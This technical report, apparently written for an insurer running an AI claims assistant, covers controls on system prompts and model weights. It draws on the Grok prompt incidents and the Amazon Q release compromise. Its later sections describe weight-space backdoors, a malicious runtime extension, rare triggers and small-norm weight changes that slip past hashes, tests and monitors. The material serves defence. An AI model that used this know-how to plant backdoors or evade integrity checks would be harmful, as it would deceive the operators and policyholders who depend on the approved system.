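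The insurer's administrators already log in with hardware keys, but the other three parts are new to them. The second administrator can question the justification, for example by asking why a full disk requires opening the prompt file. Because he approves each request when it is made, an intruder can't use an approval left over from last month, and he can phone his colleague if he doubts that she sent the request. Her access then expires, which limits what an intruder can do with her computer afterwards. If the administrators need three such repairs a week, somebody has direct access for an hour and a half out of 168 hours, or 0.9% of the time. A direct change at any other time is suspicious, whoever appears to have made it.

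Requiring a second person to approve changes gives less protection if that person approves requests without reading them. Suppose each person's account has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the other. The chance that an intruder gets both accounts is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. But an intruder who has the first account may not need the second, because its owner may approve a bad request unread. If the owner approves 30% of bad requests this way, the chance that an intruder steals the first account and gets a bad request approved is 0.05 × 0.30, or 1.5%, which is six times the chance of stealing both accounts. The chance of an intruder succeeding by either route is about 1.7%.

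The 1.5% also holds only if the intruder tries once. With three tries, each with a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one gets through is 66%, and the yearly risk from the unread requests rises to 3.3%. An approver who rejects a request should therefore call the person who supposedly made it, since an intruder who is only refused can try again.

Two-person control is weaker against insiders who cooperate. Under CM-5, NIST suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder, though three administrators can form only three pairs. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of its protections at this level, defining them as people who have lasting access to the systems that process model weights or who can request temporary access. These are the people who use the two-person system, so Anthropic's description supports it mainly as a defence against stolen accounts.

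Anthropic also tightened its rules for changing code in repositories that hold model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes need additional reviews, every commit needs a signature, and specific teams own the critical paths, the files where a bad change could do the most damage. The insurer might keep its system prompt, tool permissions and access rules in a folder with an assigned owner, so that the release tool rejects any change there that the owner hasn't approved.

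To keep its engineers productive, Anthropic uses its own model, Claude, to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files, and to help with the second look at minor updates to proposals people have already approved. This could reduce the 30% in the calculation, since reviewers with fewer trivial requests may read the others properly. But a small update to something already approved is also where a careful attacker would hide a change. The insurer has little reason to take that risk with the system prompt, because the whole file is perhaps 650 words long and a claims manager can read it in about three minutes.

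### Three failures at xAI

In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had three public failures involving the instructions for its chatbot Grok. xAI itself explained the failures, and it had an interest in blaming individuals or faulty code.

In February, users noticed an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee had added it, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, 2025). xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working, because the company had let users see its prompts.

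At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt that Grok used to reply to posts on X. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated topics, such as a baseball player's salary or the name of a streaming service. xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" and said that whoever made it had circumvented the review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised to publish its system prompts on GitHub, add checks to stop employees from editing them without review, and set up a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that automated systems had missed.

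The third failure began at about 11 p.m. on 7 July, when xAI updated code that Grok depended on and accidentally restored instructions the company had stopped using. These included replying to posts "just like a human", keeping things engaging, and reflecting the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then produced antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. xAI ran experiments to find the lines responsible, and said the update had been live for 16 hours before it disabled the bot, as reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

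Requiring a second approval would probably have stopped the February edit. The employee appears to have meant well and to have had the necessary access, but a colleague asked to approve a line protecting Musk by name might well have realized it would look bad. Making the prompts public did help, but only after the line had begun affecting answers.

The May edit is harder to judge. As heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* points out, xAI already had a review process and didn't explain how an unauthorised person could change the prompt or why nobody noticed at first. If the person changed the live prompt by a route that bypassed review, xAI needed to close that route, because adding reviewers would have made no difference. Closing routes would not have helped if a colleague had approved the edit without reading it. Of the promised measures, the monitoring team is most likely to have helped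 in either case, by shortening the few hours for which the bad answers continued.

Prompt review would have missed the July failure because, by xAI's account, the change was in the code that assembled Grok's instructions, and nobody edited the prompt itself. An impact analysis that covered the software, as NIST recommends, might have caught it. The insurer could also have its release tool record the complete text that reaches the model before and after every software update and compare the two. If a new line appears, the tool treats the update as a system prompt change and sends it to a claims manager. This check works without anyone having to guess which test questions would provoke the bad answers.

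The prompts that xAI published were little help in explaining Grok's behavior in July. In *14 posts tagged “grok”*, the programmer Simon Willison first looked for the cause in those prompts and picked out a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Two days later, xAI blamed different lines, which weren't in the published files. Willison noted that xAI published its prompts by hand and recommended that it update the public copy automatically with each release.

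Even a complete public copy covers only the prompt. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that in tests in April, Grok still avoided its old criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspects further training or some other control on the servers. Willison also relays Ian Bicking's argument that a prompt edit couldn't have pushed other companies' models so far. If he is right, how dangerous a prompt edit is can depend on the model, and an organisation should repeat its impact analysis when it changes models.

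xAI's own times suggest one more problem. Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m., and the company said it had noticed the bad replies that morning. At least three hours therefore passed between noticing the problem and disabling the bot. xAI spent some of the day experimenting to find the lines at fault, which it could have done with Grok switched off.

### An outsider's code in an official release

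The same month, an outsider got code into an official release of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the editor Visual Studio Code. The outsider used a token, a secret credential that programs use to log in, from the automated system that Amazon's cloud company, AWS, used to build the extension. AWS had given the token more permissions than it needed. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the outsider used it to commit malicious code to the extension's public repository, and the release process automatically included the code in version 1.84.0.

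The code was meant to delete users' files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025). It ran when a programmer opened the extension, and tried to call the assistant's command-line version. It failed because the outsider had made a syntax error. AWS says the code made no changes to any customer's system. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, rates the severity as medium and describes the code as inert. Without that error, the result could have been much worse, so the case is better evidence about AWS's release process than the lack of damage suggests.

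Least privilege would have stopped this attack at the start, because a build system has to read source code but rarely needs permission to change it. A required approval would have been a second barrier if the release tool had refused any commit without one. Required signatures might also have helped, as long as the stolen token didn't give access to a signing key. AWS's process apparently treated a commit's presence in the repository as proof that someone had approved it. The insurer would make the same mistake if its release tool deployed the newest version of the prompt file automatically. The tool should instead check that the claims manager has approved the commit it is about to deploy.

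AWS revoked the token, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released 1.85.0. It couldn't remove the extension from computers that already had it, so it had to ask customers to update. The insurer's prompt, by contrast, sits on its own servers, so an administrator can replace it for everyone at once.

### Emergency changes

Some changes can't wait two working days for a claims manager and another day for a staged release. Suppose that on a Saturday night, after a storm, the assistant starts telling policyholders that they can switch the electricity back on in a flooded house. The assistant handles 250 conversations an hour, and 2% of them that weekend are about electricity and flooding. Over 48 hours, 240 people would get the dangerous advice, compared with two or three if someone fixed the problem in half an hour.

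A rule that keeps intruders from altering the system prompt also hinders an engineer who wants to delete a dangerous sentence from it. This is a serious objection to change procedures, particularly because safety fixes are often urgent.

Organisations usually handle urgent changes through a separate emergency procedure. Johnson, Dempsey and colleagues' *Guide for Security-Focused Configuration Management of Information Systems* contains NIST's guidance on managing changes. According to a paraphrase in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-128 SecCM-CHANGE-7*, an emergency change may skip routine review by the change board, the group that normally approves changes. The organisation must then document the change, analyse its security impact and have the board ratify it, all by a deadline the organisation sets. The organisation also decides who may use this procedure.

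The insurer could let the engineer and the administrator on duty make an emergency change together if customers are being harmed and waiting would make it worse. A missed deadline or an embarrassing answer wouldn't justify one. They could skip the claims manager's review, the full set of 400 questions and the staged release, but they would still both have to take part, log the change and have a rollback prepared, since these steps take only minutes. The release tool would also notify both claims managers and all three administrators immediately, because the emergency route would attract an intruder with a stolen account and should therefore be the most conspicuous one.

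The change stays in force for 24 hours or until noon on the next working day, whichever is later. By then, a claims manager who took no part in it has to read the reason, the impact analysis and the results of the full tests, and approve, replace or withdraw the change. She also has someone check a sample of the conversations held under it. If nobody decides in time, the tool should stop the assistant answering questions on that subject and pass the decision to the head of claims. It shouldn't restore the old prompt, because that prompt was giving the dangerous advice.

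Most emergencies don't require anyone to write new instructions. The pair on duty can restore the previous approved version, switch off the payment tool, or take the assistant offline and send callers to the telephone line. The insurer can approve and test each of these in advance, so that staff using one at night have little left to decide. xAI could likewise have disabled Grok in July as soon as it saw the replies. Adding a new sentence to the prompt is riskier. A well-meant edit can still cause harm, as an employee's change to Grok did in February, and people who are tired and in a hurry may introduce a second fault.

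Much of the delay in an ordinary review is also waiting time. A claims manager needs only a few minutes to read a one-sentence change and its impact analysis, but the request may sit in her queue for a day and a half. The insurer can shorten the wait and still keep the review by having an approver on call. Anthropic says that its tighter procedure hasn't significantly slowed its engineers, but it gives no figures and has many more people to share the work than the insurer does.

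These replies don't fully answer the objection for a small firm. With only two claims managers, the insurer can't keep one on call every night for long, and the engineer and administrator may not know whether a new sentence about flood cover is correct. They will sometimes take the assistant offline when a small correction would have been enough, and policyholders will wait longer on the telephone after a storm. That seems acceptable for a claims assistant, though it might not be for a system people depend on for urgent medical advice.

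People also tend to send ordinary work through emergency routes. An engineer who has waited two days for one approval may call his next request an emergency. In May 2025, Anthropic still listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among the improvements it had yet to make. The insurer should count its emergency changes every quarter. If ten out of fifty changes took the emergency route and only two of those involved any danger to customers, the ordinary route is probably too slow, and people will keep avoiding it until the insurer speeds it up.

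## Checking that the running system is the approved one

The change procedure ends with a set of files that the right people have approved. An administrator with a direct login can still replace one of those files later, and a faulty disk can damage one. The insurer therefore has to keep checking that the system answering policyholders is the one its staff approved.

SP 800-53 covers this in control SI-7, software, firmware and information integrity. An organisation lists the software and data to protect, uses tools to detect unauthorised changes to them, and decides beforehand what to do if they find any. The baseline for moderate-impact systems adds checks at start-up, after certain events or at set intervals, and makes detecting unauthorised changes part of incident response. Only the high-impact baseline requires an automatic response, such as a shutdown.

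### From approved files to a running model

The basic tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. The widely used SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, whether the file is a 4-kilobyte prompt or 140 GB of weights. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash. Making another file with the same hash would take about 2^256 attempts, so in practice nobody can do it.

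As soon as the second approver accepts a release, the insurer's release tool hashes every file in it and writes the hashes to a list called a manifest. The manifest covers the weights (30 files of a little under 5 GB each), the adapter, the system prompt, the settings, the filters with their thresholds, the tool permissions and the serving software. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends a manifest for models because a computer can hash many files at once and later verify only those it uses.

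The release tool then signs the manifest. One signature covers every hash, so it also fixes which versions go together. An intruder can't combine this month's weights with last month's filter settings, even though the insurer approved each one separately.

The reference hashes should be stored separately from the weights. NSA and its partner agencies advise keeping hashes in a secure vault or a hardware security module, a device that holds keys and uses them without releasing them. If the insurer kept an unsigned list of hashes on the same server as the weights, anyone able to overwrite the weights could also replace the stored hash with one that matches the new weights.

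When a server starts, its loading program hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest. CoSAI recommends checking right after a download and ideally again just before the weights are loaded into memory, because somebody could swap a file in between. At 2 GB a second, hashing 140 GB takes 70 seconds. If a hash doesn't match, the server should fetch a fresh copy of the approved release instead of starting. This lets anyone who can corrupt one byte take a server out of service, but for a claims assistant an outage is better than running an unknown model.

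After that, the monitoring program repeats the comparison, perhaps hourly for the weights and every minute for the small files. It should run on a different machine, since someone who controls the serving machine could make a local check report a match every time.

Hashes suit parts of the system that seldom change. The policy wordings in the document index can go into the manifest, but the repair invoices that claimants upload all day can't, because nobody has approved them in advance.

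### What a signature and a build record add

A matching hash proves that a file is identical to the one used to compute the reference value, but not who made the file or whether it is safe. Tanveer (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a checksum supplied with a malicious model is no evidence of good behaviour. An intruder who can replace the weights on a provider's download page can probably also replace the hash printed beside them.

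The provider signs the manifest with its private key, and the insurer checks the signature with the matching public key, which it must have obtained separately. An intruder therefore also needs the private key to forge a signed manifest.

Private keys get stolen, however, and a thief can use one to sign anything. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, describes one solution. The service issues a certificate that names the person or program signing a model and lasts just long enough to sign it. It also records the signature in a log. An insider could still sign a bad model, but not secretly if someone at the company reads the log.

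Signatures also stay valid after a model goes out of use. If an intruder restores last year's model along with last year's manifest, every hash matches and the signature is genuine. The loading program should therefore also get the currently approved release number from the vault and check that the manifest has the same number.

A build record documents how a model was made. For one of the insurer's adapters, it would give the hashes of the original model, the training examples and the training code, all signed by the training pipeline. An adapter that an engineer trained on a laptop and slipped into the registry would have a valid hash but no build record. If the claims managers later discover that 300 training examples were wrong, the insurer can also use the build records to find every adapter trained on them.

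CoSAI advises signing a model both when training ends and when it is published, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Neither signature helps if an intruder controls the pipeline, because the pipeline will then sign a false record. For example, a signature applied at the end of Amazon Q's release process would also have covered the outsider's code.

### Model-signing standards

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) formalised a common format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) describe it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. A separate signature file lists the hash of every file in the model, including its configuration and its tokenizer, which splits text into the units the model processes, and one signature covers the whole list. Companies can sign with their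 own keys or with Sigstore's short-lived certificates.

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to CoSAI. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has integrated the format too, but it describes a prototype, in which the site automatically signs each upload with the uploader's identity. Maruseac announced a first stable release of the signing library in April 2025, but the package listing for Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), from that October, classifies it as alpha. Signing is far from universal in ordinary software too. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public code commits.

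A signature only helps customers who check it. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, the company's serving containers compare checksums automatically, but customers have to verify the signature themselves with separate tools. The verification command returns an error if anything differs, but a start-up script that ignores the error will still load the model. Under the instructions, customers also download NVIDIA's certificate from NGC, the same service that supplies the model. It would be safer to fetch the certificate once, confirm it with NVIDIA by another route, and keep it in a vault.

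### Why matching files are not enough

NVIDIA's example fetches the serving container under the movable label "latest", so two people who follow the instructions a month apart may run different software. If the insurer verifies a model on Monday and its server fetches "latest" again after a restart on Thursday, Monday's check doesn't apply to the new copy. The insurer should configure its server to request the model and the container by hash, and should raise an alert whenever a registry label changes.

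Once the weights are loaded into memory, the model's answers no longer depend on the file on disk. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) lists earlier experiments in which researchers altered bits of a model's weights in memory, including the weights of language models on graphics cards. These changes don't affect the file or its hash.

*BridgeHammer* (2026) tests a defence that hashes the weights in memory before every request and aborts the request if they have changed. The median delay was 2.42 milliseconds for a small image-recognition model of 262 kibibytes and 206 milliseconds for another of 24.3 mebibytes. At the larger model's rate, hashing the insurer's 140 GB of weights would add about 19 minutes to each request. Even at 2 GB a second it would add 70 seconds, which is still impractical.

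The insurer could instead hash one-sixtieth of the weights in memory (2.3 GB) each minute, which takes just over a second. A lasting alteration would then go unnoticed for half an hour on average and an hour at most. The reference hashes have to come from memory after a clean start, because serving software often rearranges the weights as it loads them.

Hashing the weights also can't catch faults in the serving software, some of which are accidental. In 2025, infrastructure faults at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers and went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*).

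*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, a program that trains and runs models, and a version for NVIDIA's TensorRT. Such programs accept outside extensions so that they can work with many kinds of chip, and for speed they let extensions read and write a model's numbers directly. In most of the experiments, the extension interfered with training. It made a single poisoned example enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, and the backdoor worked more than 97% of the time on three standard image collections. The paper also reports using an extension to change the outputs of a clean model already in service.

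Five malware scanners did not flag the package. Signing it wouldn't have helped, and neither would a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the published source code gets an identical file. Both methods confirm which package is installed without checking what it does to the model's numbers.

The attack requires somebody to install the extension. If the insurer's manifest lists every library by hash, the server won't start with an unlisted extension. But if an engineer mistakes the extension for a speed improvement and approves it, it will be on the list. The scanners failed because their public rule sets don't cover this kind of program, so that result may not last.

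### Altered weights in an approved file

Hashing can't help if the file was bad before the insurer computed the first hash. The NSA guidance tells deployers to inspect an imported model in an isolated environment before running it in the company's systems.

Some model formats can carry program code that runs when somebody loads the file. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, present a tool that loads a model, runs it and records its requests to the operating system, such as opening a network connection. They scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in the spring of 2026 and found 41 malicious ones, about one in 3,500. Four existing scanners, which examine files without running them, caught between 29% and 93% of the 41. The new tool took a median of 12.3 seconds per model.

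The insurer can avoid most of this danger by accepting only formats that contain numbers and no code. But the numbers can still contain a backdoor, and Ali and Case's tool misses anything that does no observable harm while it runs.

In one experiment with this kind of alteration, Tanveer changed about 0.0002% of the 2.8 billion numbers in Phi-2, or roughly 5,600. The altered model produced a chosen marker word when a trigger appeared in its input. On eight ordinary prompts, its most likely next word-piece matched the original's at every position he tested. The same fraction of the insurer's model would be 140,000 numbers, or 280 kilobytes out of 140 GB. The next hash check would reveal such a change if someone made it after approval, but the hash and the signature would both match if the provider's file already contained it.

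He also built a forensic scanner that can work without the original model. It looks for statistical oddities in the weights, searches for possible triggers, and examines the model's internal activity and outputs. In a test on 22 models, it labelled four of the five altered ones "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious", so only the "backdoored" label was of much use in this test. Five altered models are too few for a reliable detection rate, particularly since Tanveer used the same collection to develop the scanner.

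Forensic work is much easier with a trusted original, because investigators can subtract one set of weights from the other to see which numbers differ, although this doesn't show what the changed numbers do. The insurer should therefore keep an encrypted copy of each release, as the NSA guidance recommends.

### Hardware attestation

An intruder who controls a server can make it return a clean copy of a file whenever the monitoring program requests it. Hardware attestation is a defence against this. It uses a key stored in a chip or a protected part of the processor, where the server's software can't read it.

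As the server starts, the hardware records a hash of each layer of software before that layer runs, from the firmware to the operating system and the serving program. The monitoring program then sends a random number. The hardware signs the recorded hashes together with that number, which prevents an intruder from passing off an old report as new. The monitoring program checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hashes with the approved values. The vault releases the key that decrypts the weights only if the hashes match, so a server with altered software never gets a usable model.

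The attestation report covers only what the hardware measured, which by default is usually the start-up software. It covers the weights and the system prompt only if the measured software also hashes them. The report may not change if an intruder breaks into the serving program after start-up, and a malicious extension that somebody approved produces the expected hash. Graphics cards that run the model need their own attestation.

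The list of approved hashes also has to be maintained. Every firmware update changes a hash, so servers will not start after a routine security patch if nobody has updated the list. The insurer also has to trust the manufacturer and its handling of keys. Someone with physical access to a machine and the right equipment may be able to extract a key and forge reports.

These checks do not let a policyholder confirm that the approved model produced a given answer. Sharif notes in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force that signing model files does not cover the model's outputs, and that no production system signs each answer in a way that ties it to a model version.

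### Replaying live answers on a trusted copy

The insurer can also check the system's answers by running the same questions through a clean copy on a separate machine. Comparing the answers word for word doesn't work, because even an unaltered system can give different answers to the same question. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions slightly affects the total, and on a busy server that order depends on what else is running. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which one model, set to always choose the most likely word, gave 80 different answers when run 1,000 times on the same prompt.

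Their method allows for this rounding noise. The live system records the random seed it used for each answer. Given the question, the answer and the seed, the trusted copy computes which token (word-piece) it would have chosen at each position. When nothing is wrong, over 98% of tokens match exactly. Where they differ, the method measures how much higher the trusted copy scored its own choice, because rounding can change the choice only when the scores are nearly tied. Within 300 tokens, the method could distinguish a model from a version compressed to four bits per number almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when the two machines had different graphics cards.

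Suppose the insurer replays 60 of its 6,000 daily conversations, chosen at random, and builds the trusted copy's input from the approved system prompt. If tampered software changes one answer in 1,000, the chance that a day's sample contains a changed answer is 1 − 0.999^60, or about 6%. Over 30 days, the chance rises to 83%. These figures assume that the replay detects every changed answer in the sample. Because the sample consists of real conversations, it may include an attacker's secret trigger if one is in use. The replay would not detect a backdoor in the approved weights, because the trusted copy has the same backdoor.

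A mathematical proof that an approved model produced a given answer would remove the need for sampling. Karvonen and colleagues report that one system for generating such proofs took 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, a tenth the size of the insurer's. At that rate, a 300-token answer would take more than nine days.

### Detecting silent changes behind an interface

Many organisations rent a model through a provider's interface and see only the text it returns. They have no model files to hash, but researchers have found cheap ways to tell whether the model has changed.

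Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a model the single letter "x" and request one token, along with the log probabilities the model assigned to the candidate tokens, which measure how likely each was to be chosen. They average these over several requests and compare the averages with earlier ones. To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they pool the old and new results, split them at random many times, and count how often the difference is at least as large. The method can detect a single step of further training. Hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 and $332 for two older methods.

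The researchers monitored 189 interfaces from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, most of which nobody has confirmed. Two of the providers they asked declined to give details, and two didn't reply. Only 23% of the interfaces they could reach on one large marketplace return log probabilities. The method also struggled with low-rank adapters like the insurer's. In their test, one training step with an adapter moved the model about 3,000 times less than one step of ordinary training. The test changes were deliberately small, and an intruder who wanted a noticeable effect would probably need a larger one.

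Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues later developed a method that works without log probabilities. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most likely, then request answers at the lowest temperature, the setting that controls randomness. Suppose a change to the model raises one token's score by 0.05. At temperature 1, its probability rises from 50% to 51.2%, and confirming such a small shift would take tens of thousands of requests. At temperature 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, which can be detected with a handful of requests. Hourly checks with this method would cost about $2.20 a year. In 23 days of daily checks on 53 interfaces, the researchers found lasting changes on eight. One provider confirmed in its public change log that it had redirected requests for one model to a different one.

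Neither method can determine what changed. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for resellers with the same limitation. The test asks a model to pick from short lists of letters, numbers or colours, and compares how often it picks each option with how often the official service does. An audit takes 250 requests and costs at most five cents. Changing only the system prompt or a setting could make the test report a difference, even though the model was the same.

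That sensitivity is useful to the insurer because an altered prompt matters as much as an altered model. But a provider that updates its software every week could set off an alarm every week, and staff would soon stop investigating the alarms.

### Test questions and their sample sizes

Fixed test questions are a better guide to whether a change matters. Suppose the insurer keeps a set of requests that the assistant should refuse, such as a question about a neighbour's claim, and the approved version refuses 95% of them. The insurer wants to notice if the live version falls to 90%. The number of questions needed for each version is

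n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is 0.95, p₂ is 0.90 and p̄ is their average, 0.925. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, meaning a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of this size. The answer is about 435 questions per version, or 870 answers in all. Putting the same questions to both versions and comparing them one by one usually takes fewer.

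The number of questions needed depends heavily on the size of the drop. Detecting a drop from 95% to 85% takes about 140 questions per version, while detecting a drop to 94% takes about 8,160. Frequent testing also adds false alarms. If each day's answers were a fresh sample, a daily test at 5% significance would produce about 18 false alarms a year. Testing at 1% would reduce that to about four, but the insurer would need 647 questions per version.

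A change that acts only on a rare trigger will usually escape detection, whatever the test's significance level. If the trigger occurs in one question in 100,000, a set of 435 questions has a 0.4% chance of including it. An attacker can choose a much rarer trigger, such as a specific sequence of three words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^12 such sequences, and trying them all at a million a day would take about 2,700 years.

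The test questions should reach the assistant by the same route as a policyholder's, because a special test connection might bypass the altered part. Replacing some of the questions each month also helps, because anyone who learns the whole set can make the live system answer only those questions correctly.

### Choosing among the checks

| Check | What it detects | What it misses | Cost to the insurer |
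|---|---|---|---|
| File hashes, at start-up and hourly | Any change to a listed file since approval | Faults in the approved file; changes in memory | 70 seconds of hashing per server each time |
| Signature and release number | Files from an unapproved source; old releases put back | Bad files signed with a stolen key | A vault and some work on the start-up script |
| Build record | Adapters made outside the pipeline | False records from a compromised pipeline | Changes to the training pipeline |
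| Hashes of weights in memory | Lasting changes after loading | Brief changes; altered software | About a second of hashing per server each minute |
| Hardware attestation | Altered start-up software, even on a server an intruder controls | Later break-ins; bad software that somebody approved | Suitable hardware; new approved values after every update |
| Replay on a trusted copy | Altered software, prompt or weights, if they affect a sampled answer | Backdoors in the approved weights | A second machine; a stored seed for every answer |
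| Log-probability tracking | Very small changes to the model | Some adapters; the cause of any change | Cents a year, plus time spent on harmless alarms |
| Fixed test questions | Large falls in refusals or accuracy | Small falls; rare triggers | At least 435 answers to grade per run |

The insurer should start with file hashes and a signed manifest, because they are cheap, give almost no false alarms and cover the easiest ways to alter a system. It should also request models by hash instead of by label from the start, which costs almost nothing. Replay is probably the best check to add next, since it is the only one in the table that tests the weights, the prompt and the software together on real questions. Attestation is worth more to a company that rents its servers than to one that keeps them in its own locked room. To detect a backdoor that the provider shipped, the insurer has only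 the test questions and forensic scanners that are still immature, so it depends largely on how well the provider guards its own training.

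## Detecting an intrusion

A hash check can show the insurer that somebody changed its system prompt between 2:09 and 2:10 a.m., but not who did it, how they got in or what else they opened. It also can't detect an intruder who has spent a week reading files without changing any. To get those details and detect that kind of intruder, the insurer has to record what people and programs do on its systems and pick out the few actions that matter.

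The US catalogue covers intrusion detection in control SI-4, system monitoring. The control requires an organisation to decide what it wants to detect, place its monitoring where the relevant activity is visible, analyse the results and give them to named people. The moderate baseline adds automatic alerts, near-real-time analysis, and monitoring of inbound and outbound traffic. SI-4 applies to any computer system, so it doesn't list the events that matter for an AI model.

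For each of their threat categories, Zhang and colleagues list the records that might reveal an attack. They don't test any detectors, so their position paper doesn't show how many attacks monitoring these records would catch or how many false alarms it would cause. They also point out that tampering with a live model happens mostly outside the path a conversation takes. An insurer that monitors only users' messages and the assistant's answers would therefore miss most of it.

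### What to log

The insurer needs records from six places:

- the model registry, for every read, write and change of label;
- the release tool, for proposals, approvals and deployments;
- the servers' operating systems, for changed files and for programs that start, stop or interfere with each other;
- the login service, for successful and failed logins;
- the network boundary, for how much data leaves and where it goes;
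- the assistant itself, for each conversation's prompt version, retrieved passages and tool calls.

Each log entry should give the time, the account, the machine, the action and the result. The log should also include refused requests, because a thief exploring with a stolen account will usually try several things the account isn't allowed to do. The clocks of the systems that write the log also have to agree. If the registry's clock runs four minutes slow, a deployment made two minutes after its approval will appear to have happened two minutes before it.

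One conversation might produce 100 log entries, so 6,000 conversations a day would produce 600,000, and the servers' routine activity could bring the total to a million. At 1 KB each, that is 1 GB a day or 365 GB a year, which is cheap to store. Deleting logs after 30 days would save very little, and an investigation may need older ones. ByteDance's former employees say they spent months looking for the cause of their faults.

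The logs are also a target for theft because they can contain sensitive data. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a travel assistant books a flight correctly, but its logging software saves the customer's full card details in plain text. The insurer's logs could just as easily contain injury reports. The insurer should remove such details before storing an entry, limit who may read the logs, and record who reads them.

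### Logs that administrators cannot rewrite

An intruder with an administrator's account can delete the log entries that show how they got in, and so can a dishonest administrator. The usual defence is to copy each entry to a separate machine within seconds, through an account that can add entries but can't change or delete them. None of the insurer's three administrators should have a login on that machine, so in a firm this small, an outside service may have to run it.

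The log machine can also chain the entries together. For entry number n it computes

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

where H is a hash function and hₙ₋₁ is the hash from the entry before. Anyone who alters entry 500 changes its hash and every later one. Somebody who controls the log machine could recompute the whole chain, so the machine should send its latest hash every hour to a person outside the IT department, such as the company's auditor. An intruder could then rewrite at most the last hour without causing a mismatch.

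Stopping a log is easier than falsifying it, so the insurer can have every source send a short message each minute and raise an alert when one stops. Zhang and colleagues also suggest comparing the number of events a program sent with the number that arrived. They propose this check for performance data, but it works equally well here. If the serving program counted 41,200 entries in an hour and the log holds 38,900, someone should investigate the missing 2,300.

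An intruder who takes over a server can make it send false log entries from then on, but cannot change or delete the earlier entries, which show the break-in.

### Events that should raise an alert

| Event | Where to look | Likely innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| An account other than the release tool's writes to a model file | Registry and server logs | An approved repair |
| The version label moves to a version that nobody approved | Registry and release tool | An engineer labels a test version by mistake |
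| Somebody changes a setting that determines which model or library a server loads | Server logs | A software update |
| A program attaches to the serving program's memory | Server logs | An engineer is looking for a fault |
| An account reads far more model data than its work requires | Registry and network logs | A move to a new server |
| An approval is suspiciously fast, or comes from the proposer's computer | Release tool | A careless approver |
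| A log source goes quiet | Log machine | A crashed server |
| Somebody opens a decoy file or uses a decoy account | Registry, servers and login service | A backup program or virus scanner |

Zhang and colleagues include unauthorised writes, label changes, loading settings and attached programs among their signals of "live model poisoning". In their registry example, an intruder uses stolen credentials to publish an altered model under a movable label such as "latest". The application does not fetch the altered model until it next restarts, so an alert on the label change could reach someone before any user gets an altered answer.

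The loading settings need their own alert because someone can change them without altering any approved file. A server typically reads the location of its model from an environment variable, a named value that programs look up when they start. Another environment variable can make a program load an extra library before its own. Only the insurer's release tool should set either variable.

A debugger attaches to a running program, and the operating system then lets it read and change that program's memory. Engineers do this all the time on test machines but have little reason to do it on a live server, so the insurer can raise an alert every time without causing many false alarms. The insurer's rolling hash of the weights in memory would take half an hour on average to find an alteration made this way, and it doesn't cover the system prompt.

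An altered model can also arrive through the approved route. To detect this, Zhang and colleagues suggest scoring how much each update changes the model's weights. One measure is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If a routine update shifts each of a model's 70 billion weights by 0.0001, its norm is 0.0001 × √70,000,000,000, or about 26. A backdoor that shifts only 140,000 weights, by 0.01 each, has a norm of 0.01 × √140,000, or about 3.7, so an alarm set to go off at large norms would not detect it.

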